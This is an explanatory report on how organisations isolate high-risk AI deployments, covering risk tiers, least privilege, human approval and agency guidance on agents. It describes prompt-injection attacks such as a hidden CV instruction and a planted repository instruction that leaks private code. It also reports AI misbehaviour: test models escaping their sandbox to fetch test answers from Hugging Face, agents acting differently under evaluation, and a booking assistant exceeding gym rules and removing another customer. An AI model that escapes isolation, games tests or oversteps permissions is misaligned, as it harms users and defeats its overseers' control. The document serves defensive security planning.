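# How organisations isolate high-risk AI deployments

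## Why some AI deployments need extra controls

Organisations often put the same artificial intelligence (AI) model to several uses, and some of those uses can do far more damage than others. A deployment is one model put to one use, with its particular data, tools, permissions and users. Organisations isolate a high-risk deployment by separating its accounts, data, network and computing environment from everything else, so that a failure stays contained. They usually also limit what the model can read and do, and have people check its more consequential outputs.

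Suppose a bank buys access to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text, and uses it in three departments. The IT department has it decide which employees may open which computer systems. The legal department has it summarise confidential files. The software team runs it as an AI agent, a system in which a model chooses and takes actions through software tools, and lets it change the bank's production system, the live software and data that customers depend on. Although the model is the same, a mistake would cause different harm in each department. In the IT department, it could give a trainee access to the payments system. In the legal department, it could reveal a client's secrets to someone with no right to see them. In the software team, it could take online banking down for every customer.

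Assessing the model alone would miss most of the risks of a deployment. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that the same text can be harmless in a chatbot that is not connected to other systems and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. How a model is used also affects how often attacks succeed. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published results from testing Claude Opus 4.6, a model it has since replaced, against prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in the material a model reads. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts worked in a constrained coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1%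 with them.

The bank's first use involves "access decisions", a term with two senses. It can mean decisions about a person's access to a job, a loan or a welfare benefit, or decisions about a user's access to a computer system, which the IT department's model handles. Mistakes in the two cases harm different people. If a model wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears the loss and may never learn the reason. If it wrongly lets an employee into the payments system, the bank and its customers bear the loss, but if it wrongly refuses access, the employee mostly loses some time with the help desk.

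### Compensating controls

In security standards, a safeguard that stands in for a better one is called a compensating control. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), the rulebook for businesses that handle card data, allows one when a legitimate, documented constraint prevents a business from meeting a requirement as written. The substitute must serve the purpose of the original requirement, protect about as well, go beyond what the standard already demands for the same item, and address any extra risk created by not meeting the requirement as written. A new safeguard cannot make up for a required task that the business failed to do in the past.

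In the Council's example of a substitute that fails, a business sends administrators' passwords unencrypted and points to its rules on password complexity and lockouts. Those rules don't stop an eavesdropper from reading a password in transit. The Council's example of a substitute that could pass is much closer to the AI case. A vendor has not yet released the fix for a flaw that attackers can reach over the network, so the business divides its internal network into segments, admits only the devices that need the vulnerable connection, and monitors all traffic to it. These measures leave the flaw in place but reduce the number of people who can reach it.

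*Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote mainly for federal agencies, is less strict. It also lets an organisation substitute a control because the preferred one is not cost-effective or interferes with its work. The organisation must explain why it could not use the preferred control and how the substitute meets the requirement, then assess and accept the remaining risk. For example, a small office without enough staff to split sensitive duties between two people can audit more often or screen its employees more strictly.

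The preferred control for an AI deployment would be a test or proof that the model makes no serious errors, has no hidden flaws and never follows instructions contained in the documents it reads. Nobody can yet guarantee any of these, and the reason is different for each.

### Why no test can clear a model

Errors are the most familiar problem. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of risks in LLM applications. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output credible enough to influence a decision, rose from ninth place to seventh and is one of the top risks by number of incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Testers can measure how often a model errs on the questions they thought to ask, but the model will face other questions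 when it works on the bank's legal files.

Hidden flaws are harder to deal with because someone may have planted them deliberately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), with partner agencies from seven other countries, issued guidance on AI supply chains, meaning the data, models, software and services that an organisation gets from others. One danger it covers is the backdoor, where an attacker tampers with a model so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. A tester who does not know the trigger could find it only by chance. Checksums and digital signatures confirm that a model file matches what its source published, but they cannot detect tampering before publication. The agencies recommend buying from reputable suppliers, testing repeatedly and scanning for malicious content, but they add that a trusted supplier does not remove all the risk and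 that it is hard to verify how well the scanning tools work.

The argument that a fix may never come is strongest for prompt injection. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. In SQL injection, an attack nearly 30 years old, the attacker types a database command into an ordinary box on a web page, and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the developer's command separate from the visitor's text so that the database can never run the text as a command.

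An LLM has no boundary between the developer's instructions and outside material. Both reach it in one prompt, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, and the model may comply, although the candidate never had access to the system. Developers can make such attacks less likely to succeed by training the model to give priority to their instructions, or by marking the outside text as data. Blocking known attack phrases is less effective, because an attacker can endlessly reword the same request.

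Newer results qualify the earlier ones without overturning them. OpenAI also expects some attacks on AI browsers to persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. But Anthropic's later model Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

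That is a large improvement, but zero successes in 129 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 2%, and real attackers do not pick their attacks at random. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that some leading models now fall to under 1% of the attacks from a human contest, yet a more capable automated attacker still reliably tricked models that had looked robust. The tests covered Google's Gemini models and several models with downloadable weights, so the result does not bear directly on Opus 5. But a bank attracts capable attackers and would be unwise to assume that Opus 5 would resist them better.

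The current damage from prompt injection is less clear. Practitioners ranked it first on OWASP's list for the third year running, but it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says the gap exists because security teams work hard on defence, which keeps successful attacks out of the public record. That may be right, but the record would look the same if practitioners were overrating the threat. The case for extra controls depends more on what a single successful attack could reach than on how common such attacks are.

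Most of the extra controls sit outside the model, partly because models are unreliable at protecting themselves. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine defensive set-ups and more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while a check on the model's output, written in ordinary application code, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The test probably favoured the check, because the researchers had planted the secrets and knew what it had to block.

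OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) illustrates the idea with an everyday example. A company that lets its customer service staff give refunds knows that some customers will lie to them, so it uses a fixed system to limit the amount, even when an employee believes the lie.

Such safeguards probably do not count as compensating controls in the card industry's strict sense. *All About INFI*, a set of slides by O'Connor and Bloomfield for the PCI Council, rules out business convenience and poor planning as grounds for a compensating control. A bank that hands its access requests to an LLM to save time has chosen its constraint, because it could have left the work with a clerk. The card industry's example is also temporary, since the vendor will presumably release the fix, whereas no comparable fix for LLMs is on the way. NIST's wording fits better. The stricter reading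 is still useful, because organisations can easily forget once a project has started that they could choose not to use an LLM. David C writes that an LLM may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

### Four families of control

An organisation first sorts its AI deployments by the harm they could do and assigns each a risk tier, which determines the controls it must have. Stanford University, for example, sorts its AI systems this way. Without tiers, a bank would either burden its meeting-notes tool with the safeguards of a payments system or give its payments system only the safeguards of a meeting-notes tool.

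NIST has federal agencies rate their systems low, moderate or high against three kinds of loss:

- **Confidentiality** fails when the bank's summariser shows a client's file to the wrong employee.
- **Integrity** fails when a model alters an account balance that should have stayed as it was.
- **Availability** fails when the coding agent deletes a database and customers cannot log in.

A system's overall level is the highest of its three ratings, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A coding agent that could halt payments is therefore high-impact even if it never sees a secret. NIST uses the highest rating because damage to one of the three usually spreads to the others. The scheme suits AI with access to computer systems better than AI that decides who gets a loan. A model that unfairly rejects applicants may leak no data, corrupt none and stay online. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang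 therefore include fairness and accountability among the security objectives for LLM systems.

Isolation limits the blast radius, which is everything that one failure or compromise could damage. David C suggests estimating it by assuming that a successful prompt injection is as bad as giving the attacker the model's tools directly. If a coding agent holds the password to the production database, the attacker could damage the whole database. If the agent has its own account and network and works on a test copy, a bad command damages only the copy. Six cyber security agencies have published guidance on building such separate environments for AI agents.

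Data limits restrict what a model can read and where it can send that data. They apply the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Google's *Controls*, a list of safeguards for AI systems, treats least privilege as the upper bound on an agent's permissions and recommends narrowing them further for each request, so that an agent filling in a form shares only the information appropriate to that form. David C passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when an LLM reads text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A model reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. Data limits also make a model less useful. If the bank's summariser can open the files of only one case, it cannot notice that another case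 contradicts them.

Human review means that a person examines a model's output or decision, sometimes only after it has taken effect. Human approval is narrower and means that an action waits for someone's consent before it takes effect. Google recommends both user approval before an agent alters a user's data or acts on the user's behalf, and logs that people can audit later. Approval can stop a deletion, while a later review can only discover it, which helps if there is a backup but can't undo the leak of a confidential file. One card industry rule requires businesses to review user accounts and access rights at least every six months, so a permission wrongly granted just after one review can stand for almost half a year. Approval takes up people's time, however, and their attention declines when most of the requests are harmless, a problem known as approval fatigue. The bank might reasonably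 require approval before its coding agent deletes anything and settle for spot checks on routine summaries.

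## Stanford University's risk tiers for AI systems

Stanford University has published the risk tiers it uses for AI systems, with examples and controls for each. The main document is the *AI Security Framework (AISF)*. Stanford writes that the framework is "not a policy or a mandate", but also that nobody may deploy a system that fails review and that staff who certify a system inaccurately can face discipline.

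The framework covers only AI systems that handle administrative data (records used to run the university, such as admissions, staff and financial records), health information, or other data that Stanford classes as High Risk. It excludes traditional statistical models, such as regressions, and software that only follows fixed rules.

Stanford classified its data by risk before it classified its AI systems. Its *Risk Classifications* rates job postings and campus maps as Low Risk, student records and admission applications as Moderate Risk, and health information and Social Security numbers as High Risk. The AI tiers have the same three names, which can cause confusion, but they also depend on what a system can do, how it influences decisions, how autonomous it is and who outside Stanford is exposed to it.

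### The three tiers

Stanford's *Know Your Risks* defines the tiers. A system fits a tier if it has any of the features listed for that tier, and each tier includes the controls of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Features, any of which is enough | Some of Stanford's examples | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Serves internal information needs only; handles only Low Risk data and can only read it; has no effect on legal or compliance outcomes and no outside exposure; is easy to reverse | Search, spam filters, a research chatbot | A self-deployment checklist, users who know good practice, continuous reassessment by the owner |
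| Moderate | Analyses internal business data; informs internal decisions; uses tools in a limited way within a set workflow | Customer service chatbots, budget forecasting, deepfake detection | Regular monitoring, accuracy tests, a feedback channel, clearly stated limitations, a way to escalate problems to a person |
| High | Handles, or executes tool calls affecting, administrative data, High Risk data or health information; works with some autonomy across the university's central databases without human oversight; takes actions that are hard or impossible to reverse | Admissions screening, financial aid decisions, medical diagnosis aids, HR functions | Human oversight, a data risk assessment, an annual review, keeping the data's owner informed, a tested kill switch that halts the system at once |

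The people who deploy a system classify its risk themselves. If they rate it low or moderate, they complete the checklist and can deploy it immediately. High-tier systems, and third-party products that Stanford has not approved, need a data risk assessment first. Stanford says it chose this design so that central review would not become a bottleneck.

### Whose authority the agent uses

Stanford also classifies AI systems by whose authority they act under and who receives their output. An individual agent, such as ChatGPT or the coding tool Cursor, works under one person's login and mostly for that person. The main risk Stanford names is data exfiltration, in which sensitive data leaves the university, for instance in a prompt or an attachment. An internal workflow agent runs under a department's account, often with elevated privileges, and might process grants or screen résumés. Here the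 main risk is privileged action at scale, because one wrong setting or model error can affect many records. An external-facing agent talks to applicants, patients, donors or the public, and the main risks Stanford names are reputational, legal and regulatory, such as liability for a chatbot's false answer.

An agent's category determines some of its controls. Users of individual agents get training and a list of approved tools, workflow agents need narrow permissions and a test environment, and external-facing agents must disclose that they are AI. The category does not affect whether a system needs a data risk assessment, so a moderate-tier chatbot for prospective students can go live through the same self-service route as a budget forecast that only staff will see.

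Stanford lists actions that should need human approval in all three categories: external communications, permission changes, publishing, spending, deletions, deployments and updates to a system of record (the authoritative database for something, such as enrolment). The list covers actions that change something or send something out, but not reading or summarising, so a tool that only informs people depends on its readers to catch mistakes. Stanford's companion guide, *Responsible Agentic AI*, also recommends read-only access unless an agent truly needs to write, and small batches before large ones.

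### Classifying three deployments

Stanford lists admissions screening as an example of high-tier AI use. That seems right for a model that scores applications so that staff can read the most promising ones first, since an applicant with a low score may never get a careful reading. Without that example, though, someone could make a decent case from the listed features that the model is moderate-tier. Applications are Moderate Risk data, a tool that only displays a score doesn't change any database, and "informs internal decisions" is a moderate-tier feature. The high-tier features don't mention decisions about people.

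The screener is an internal workflow agent, and Stanford mentions biased admissions outcomes for that category. If the office calculated the scores with a regression instead, the AI framework would not apply, although applicants could face the same bias.

A read-only summariser of health records is harder to assign to a tier. It can't alter a record, which suggests the low tier, but it reads some of the most sensitive data that Stanford holds. Its summaries can also mislead. In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) describe ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's whole record. In 719 summaries from autumn 2025, they estimated an average of 0.73 statements per summary that had no basis in the record and 1.60 that contradicted it. Half of the summaries had no more than one such error. Errors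 in the pilot included events in the wrong order and confused lab values.

Stanford (2026) reported that physicians who gave feedback on 100 AI-written hospital discharge summaries found inaccuracies in 20%, omissions in 25% and invented content in 2%. One physician thought one summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk. These figures count summaries in which a physician noticed a problem, so they are not comparable with the figures that count individual claims. Both sets suggest that serious harm from a single summary is uncommon, but a read-only tool can still cause harm through the person who reads its output.

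The summariser's tier depends on how one reads the first high-tier feature, "handles, or executes tool calls affecting" sensitive data. If "handles" includes reading, the summariser is high-tier. If it covers only actions that change the data, the summariser is moderate, because it informs internal decisions, and it could go live on a self-certified checklist. The first reading is safer, and it fits Stanford's practice of treating health information as High Risk. (ChatEHR itself went through a separate process that the hospital set up in 2023, with its own tiers.)

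ChatEHR's agent category is also unclear. Its chat window serves one clinician at a time and looks like an individual agent, but its scheduled jobs, such as checking which patients might be eligible for hospice care, look like internal workflow agents.

Stanford says its tiers take account of actions, but whether a system gets a tier at all depends only on its data. A coding agent that can deploy changes to the student records system is clearly high-tier, because it touches administrative data and a bad deployment could destroy records. A similar agent that maintains a research group's public website and touches no administrative or High Risk data is out of scope, so the controls don't apply to it, even though it could take the site offline.

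The coding agent's category also depends on whose login it uses. Under a developer's own account, it would be an individual agent, and Stanford describes the blast radius of such agents as "bounded to the individual". This is too optimistic if the developer can deploy to production. Stanford warns in its companion guide that agents often inherit their users' permissions, so this agent could damage anything the developer could. Stanford also advises staff never to let an agent deploy to production without review, which would help if they follow it.

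### When a system fits more than one tier

Each of these deployments has features from more than one tier, and Stanford does not say which tier should then apply. It does classify mixed data by the highest class present. When agents call other agents, it applies the controls of the highest category in the chain to the whole chain. Harvard's *Risk Classification* applies the same highest-level rule to whole systems, as NIST does for federal agencies.

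Stanford's tiers need the same rule, that a system's highest-tier feature decides its tier. Being safe in one respect does not make up for being dangerous in another. The summariser cannot delete patients' records, but it could still leak them. The rule would also fix a problem in the low tier. Taken literally, "any of" makes an agent that serves only internal information needs low-tier even if it can also wipe a database. Under the rule, a system would be low-tier only if it had no moderate or high feature, which is presumably what Stanford intended.

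The safer reading leads to over-classification. It places the screener, the summariser and the coding agent in the high tier and applies the same list of controls to all three, although they are very different systems. A kill switch is vital for an agent that is in the middle of deleting a database, but it is much less useful for a summariser that acts only when a clinician queries it. Accuracy tests matter more for the summariser.

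The US Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for the government's most sensitive computer systems, rejected the highest-wins approach for this reason. Its *Security Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2012) keeps a system's ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate, so organisations can match controls to each rating and make fewer adjustments afterwards. A similar profile for the summariser might be high for data and low for actions. But three levels on each of three scales make 27 possible profiles, and Stanford wants people without security training to classify their own systems. A single tier is probably better for Stanford, provided someone can waive a control that serves no purpose.

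The highest-wins rule also depends on the high tier being reasonably narrow, and the broad reading of "handles" would make it far too wide. The framework covers only systems that touch administrative data, High Risk data or health information. If handling any of these made a system high-tier, every system in scope would be high-tier. Stanford can't mean this, because it lists budget forecasting, which needs the university's financial records, as moderate. A workable compromise would be to treat any system that reads High Risk data or health information as high-tier, and to judge systems that use other administrative data by what they do with it.

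The paperwork for a high-tier system takes less time than it used to. Before February 2024, a data risk assessment typically took four to six weeks after submission, according to Stanford's *Understanding Data Risk Assessments*. The form now takes less than 45 minutes for someone who has the details ready, and most reports appear automatically on submission, according to Stanford's *Getting started with DRAs*. If the form flags a risk, the team that submitted it makes and documents the recommended fix, and the privacy and security offices then review the case.

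The assessment may not cover the right risks, because Stanford designed it to review transfers of sensitive data to and from outside organisations. Applicants should be ready to say what data is involved, why they need it, where they will store it and how long they will keep it. None of this covers the actions a system can take. The assessment suits the summariser fairly well, but the coding agent might send no data outside Stanford and pass easily without anyone reviewing its ability to delete the student records system.

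### Reclassification after a change

Stanford requires a new risk classification when a system gains write permission or access to more data or new tools, or when its audience, purpose or underlying model changes materially. An incident or near miss that reveals an unknown risk also triggers reclassification. The system then returns to the pre-deployment review stage.

A small addition to the summariser can create a new risk. Suppose a referral letter from another clinic contains a prompt injection. While the tool can only show text to a clinician, the injection can distort a summary. If the tool is later allowed to send email, the same injection might get it to forward the record to a stranger. Many harmless tools send email, and the new danger here comes from combining that ability with access to confidential records.

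Such additions are hard to resist because they make the tool more useful. When ChatEHR's developers added records from outside health providers, users immediately expected scanned documents as well, according to Shah and colleagues. For the hospital's automated jobs, which perform fixed tasks, staff keep test cases with answers that clinicians have checked, and they rerun the tests whenever a model is updated or withdrawn.

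Reassigning the tier is not enough, because the high tier has no upper limit. A summariser that is already high-tier stays there when it gains access to email, and would stay there if it gained the power to change prescriptions. Only the renewed review could take account of the difference between those powers. University of St. Thomas' *University Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tiers* includes a further level, which requires executive review, for AI that coordinates work across several university systems with little or no human intervention. More levels would help Stanford a little, but someone must still notice each change. This is hardest when a vendor adds an AI feature to software that the university already uses.

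### The weakness of self-classification

People who deploy AI systems at Stanford have a reason to rate them moderate risk rather than high risk, because they can launch a moderate-risk system the same day. The threat of discipline discourages this, but it works best against people who know they are misclassifying a system. The admissions office, for example, could sincerely believe that its screener only informs a human decision, and so rate it moderate.

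US federal agencies have faced a similar temptation on a larger scale, because they decide which of their own AI uses are "high-impact" and must then apply minimum safeguards to those uses or stop them. A use is high-impact if AI is a principal basis for certain consequential decisions or actions. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline, in some cases removing the label. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they would have presumed to be high-impact but decided were not, often because the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

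Some of those decisions may well have been correct. NASA, for example, said it had identified three uses as potentially high-impact but found on closer assessment that they did not meet the criteria. But the timing is suspicious, and the test is open to dispute. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. The admissions screener would plainly count under that standard.

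People who classify systems honestly also struggle. In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026), 78 employees of a large company used an online questionnaire to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act, which has its own high-risk category. They had trouble with the legal definitions and the law's scope, but clear explanations and practical examples helped. Specialists can have difficulty too, as *Risky Business Safe Bets*, from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, could not conclusively classify 69 of 628 AI uses at startups under the same law. Stanford's criteria are much shorter than the Act, but the trouble with "handles" suggests that short criteria can also be hard to apply. More examples near the line between moderate and high risk would probably help more than refining the definitions.

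Under-classification is also hard to detect, because a system that its deployer rates low or moderate risk usually gets no outside review before launch. Each year, Stanford could pick some of these systems at random and have the security office reclassify them without seeing the original rating. The rate of disagreement would show how reliable the other ratings are. This check would still miss undeclared systems. For example, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the tax agency's AI inventory omitted several AI tools contracted to help build criminal cases.

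Stanford has published no evidence that its tiers reduce incidents. Even a fall in reported incidents would be hard to interpret, because better monitoring tends to uncover more incidents and staff may be reluctant to report a failure in a system they certified themselves.

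## Guidance from six cyber security agencies on separating AI agents

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026 by six government cyber security agencies, recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This is stricter than Stanford's policy, which lets staff deploy agents in any tier, provided they pass review and apply the right controls. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the guidance with two agencies from the United States and one each from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies, named the main risks as privilege escalation (an agent gaining more power than it should have), emergent behaviour and gaps in accountability.

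Agents share the weaknesses of the LLMs inside them, including prompt injection, and every tool or data source an agent uses gives an attacker another way in. An agent also acts on the results of its earlier steps, so one mistake can lead to others. The agencies therefore advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A bank that follows this advice might let an agent mark duplicate customer records for deletion but not delete them, even though someone must spend time checking the list. The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents, such as dropping a low-value process.

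### How a procurement agent could go wrong

The agencies describe an invented company whose agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To reduce friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and checks these permissions only at launch. Least privilege would have limited the damage most at this point, for example by letting the agent draft contract changes and propose payments but not finalise either. The agencies also recommend dividing work between agents with separate roles, such as "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent reading suppliers' emails could not also pay the suppliers.

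Over time, the company's other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs and actions. The agencies recommend that agents authenticate each other and that organisations control what passes between them. Authentication would not have been enough here, because a manipulated procurement agent still has a valid identity. A payments agent would also need to check each claim, for example by comparing an invoice with the signed contract.

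Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing each agent's permissions separately misses this kind of dependence. An agent that cannot make payments still has some power over them if it can influence an agent that can. Parisel proposes mapping these influences by linking two agents if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. Each link gets a score for how far apart the agents' powers are in the organisation. In a company divided first into departments, two systems in the same department are 1/8 apart and two in different departments are 1/2 apart, and sensitive data can as much as double either figure. The security team then examines the links that reach a threshold it chooses. Parisel illustrates the method with a made-up company and has not tested it in a real one, but a bank could draw a rough map without the scores.

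The attacker gets in by compromising a low-risk tool that the agent uses, such as a currency converter. A list of approved tools and versions would block an unknown converter or an unapproved update, but it would not catch a hidden flaw in the approved version. The agencies acknowledge that compromised third-party components can be very difficult to detect. Running the converter with its own permissions would be safer, since it doesn't need access to contracts.

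In the scenario, however, the attacker inherits all the agent's privileges and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with little authority gets a trusted program to misuse its greater authority. The attacker sends the agent carefully written requests, which it carries out. The payment system accepts the approvals because it checks only whether the procurement agent is authorised to approve payments.

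To address this problem, one of the new controls in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) recommends that an agent's tools take only actions that are allowed both for the user who invoked the agent and for the agent on that particular task. If a trainee who cannot approve payments asks the agent to approve one, the request fails. The user's limits don't help if the attacker's request arrives while the agent is working for the finance director, who can approve payments. The task limits could still block it, for example if the director had only asked for a summary of the contracts.

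The fraudulent payments trigger no alerts. If the company had required human approval for payments, a reviewer could have stopped them, but only by noticing something wrong, such as a change in the supplier's bank details. Monitoring for unusual payments could also have raised an alarm.

Finally, the audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection. They accurately record that the procurement agent approved the payments, so making them impossible to alter would not have helped. To help investigators learn what led to each approval, the agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved. The company could then have seen that each bad payment followed an output from the currency converter, though finding this might still have taken a while because agents produce long, repetitive logs.

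### Building a separate domain for high-risk agents

The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and isolating them in several ways. Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates, and should not share an account with an employee or another agent. The organisation should keep a register of its agents and deny access to any agent not on it. Under the new Australian controls, the register lists each agent's owner, purpose, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and data.

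A register of this kind could help with undeclared systems that Stanford's self-classification might miss, because an undeclared agent could not log in under its own identity. It could still use an employee's login, and its actions would then look like the employee's. To address one version of this problem, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual March 2026 changes* (2026) recommends forbidding staff who use their own devices for sensitive government work from giving unapproved agents access.

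An agent's credentials, such as the keys it uses to log in, should expire when its job is done. An attacker who steals a permanent key can use it until someone notices, but a ten-minute key may expire before the attacker tries it. For especially powerful actions, the agencies recommend issuing a credential only when the agent needs it. The September controls also recommend that software never use the same credentials in test and production systems, so that a key stolen from a test system does not work on the real one.

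Separate networks limit how far an attacker can move. In another of the agencies' invented scenarios, an attacker compromises a scheduling component used by a customer support agent, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds because the company has not separated its agents properly. Australia's March principles recommend dividing systems into network zones according to their importance and how much the organisation trusts them, and allowing only authorised, monitored connections between zones. A bank could give its support agent a single connection to the refund system and allow only refund requests through it.

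The support agent's second weakness is that, after the attack, it still relies on the permission check the company ran when the agent started up. The agencies recommend a central service that checks every request when the agent makes it. If the bank's security team withdraws a permission at 10:05, a request that needs it at 10:06 fails. Constant checking adds some delay, and agents have to stop if the service breaks down, but stopping is usually the safer outcome for a high-risk agent.

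Agents should use only approved tools, and organisations should describe those tools in plain, standard language. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and they choose those with persuasive descriptions more often. A persuasive description could therefore lead an agent to choose a malicious tool.

High-risk agents should also have no write access to logs, so other software has to record what they do. The agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the insider has no authority to delete them. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed and approved it.

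Even a carefully separated environment can fail. On 24 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI measured the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype. The models found and exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, which helped them reach the internet from their test environment. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test answers. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour, and a procurement agent is much less likely to attempt anything similar. But isolation depends on software, and a capable agent might find flaws in it. The directorate still recommends isolating agents, as one of several overlapping layers of protection.

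### The cost of narrow permissions

Narrow permissions are hard to set for an agent whose tasks keep changing. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where developers store code in repositories. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository its user can open. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise the open issues in one repository.

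Giving an agent more access than its task needs is dangerous. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. A token limited to reading the public repository would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix code, which requires write permission, and the one after might involve a different repository. The user must either approve each extension or grant broad access at the start, and busy people tend to grant broad access. Agents can't be relied on to choose the narrower option either. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

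Parkinson and colleagues propose giving the agent a small set of permanent permissions and letting it borrow others for a short time, within limits set by its owner. Each borrowed permission would use up part of a budget, with permission to write using more than permission to read. The agent could see how much each permission would use when planning its work. They have not yet tested how well this works. An agent under an attacker's control might use up the whole budget, but the owner's limits would still apply because separate software would enforce them.

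### Who decides when an agent can do more

The agencies recommend giving an agent little access and autonomy at first, and adding more in stages. The bank's coding agent might first read a test copy of the software, then propose changes for a developer to make, and later make small changes itself. The bank would keep evaluating the agent and take permissions away if it performed badly.

The agencies do not specify how well an agent must perform before it moves to the next stage. They also warn that agents may behave differently when being evaluated, and that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation nearly impossible. Good performance at one stage is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will perform at the next, particularly if the next stage allows new kinds of action. The bank could get better evidence by having the agent propose each new kind of action for several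 months and recording how often developers reject or correct its proposals.

At every stage, the people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An agent might misjudge the danger of an action, or a prompt injection might mislead it into treating the action as routine. The agencies recommend classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Their examples of actions that need approval include resetting systems, deleting critical records and sending data out of the network.

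The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before taking an action with moderate stakes, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Agreement may be a weak check if the agents all run on the same model, since one planted instruction could mislead them all. A fixed payment limit, like the refund limit in OpenAI's example, would be a more independent check.

Predicting which actions will need approval is also difficult. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Booking a gym class sounds low-risk, so a designer could easily have failed to require approval for removing other people from waiting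 lists. Listing the few actions that the agent may take alone and requiring approval for everything else would be safer, but would mean more interruptions.

### Is the low-risk limit too strict?

The agencies' advice is somewhat inconsistent. They recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks, but also explain how to approve high-stakes actions and isolate high-risk agents. This is probably because many organisations already use agents for riskier work. The agencies note that agents operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and organisations that ignore the recommended limit still need advice on using agents safely.

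The agencies don't define "low-risk" or make clear whether an organisation should judge the risk before or after adding controls. A procurement agent with access to payments would always be off limits if the risk were judged before, but might be acceptable if it were judged after and the agent could only propose payments to a human. The Australian Signals Directorate's July statement seems closer to the more permissive view, as it advises organisations to begin with lower-risk uses "before expanding autonomy, privileges and operational scope". In August, however, the directorate told individuals to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

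The Australian Signals Directorate's advice on using AI for defence is also hard to reconcile with the limit. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes a security team that gives a model "relatively broad permissions" to study the organisation's systems, user accounts and known weaknesses. The model finds ways that several minor flaws could combine into a serious attack. This work is valuable, but the information is highly sensitive because an attacker could use the same list of weaknesses.

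The joint guidance also gives no figures for how much any control reduces incidents or what it costs, and its main scenarios are invented. It contains more than a hundred recommendations but does not rank them, which is a problem for a small organisation that can afford only a few. Most of the controls are established practice in ordinary computer security, so there is good reason to expect them to help with agents too. However, a bank could not use that experience to decide whether to spend more on separate networks or on more people to approve payments.

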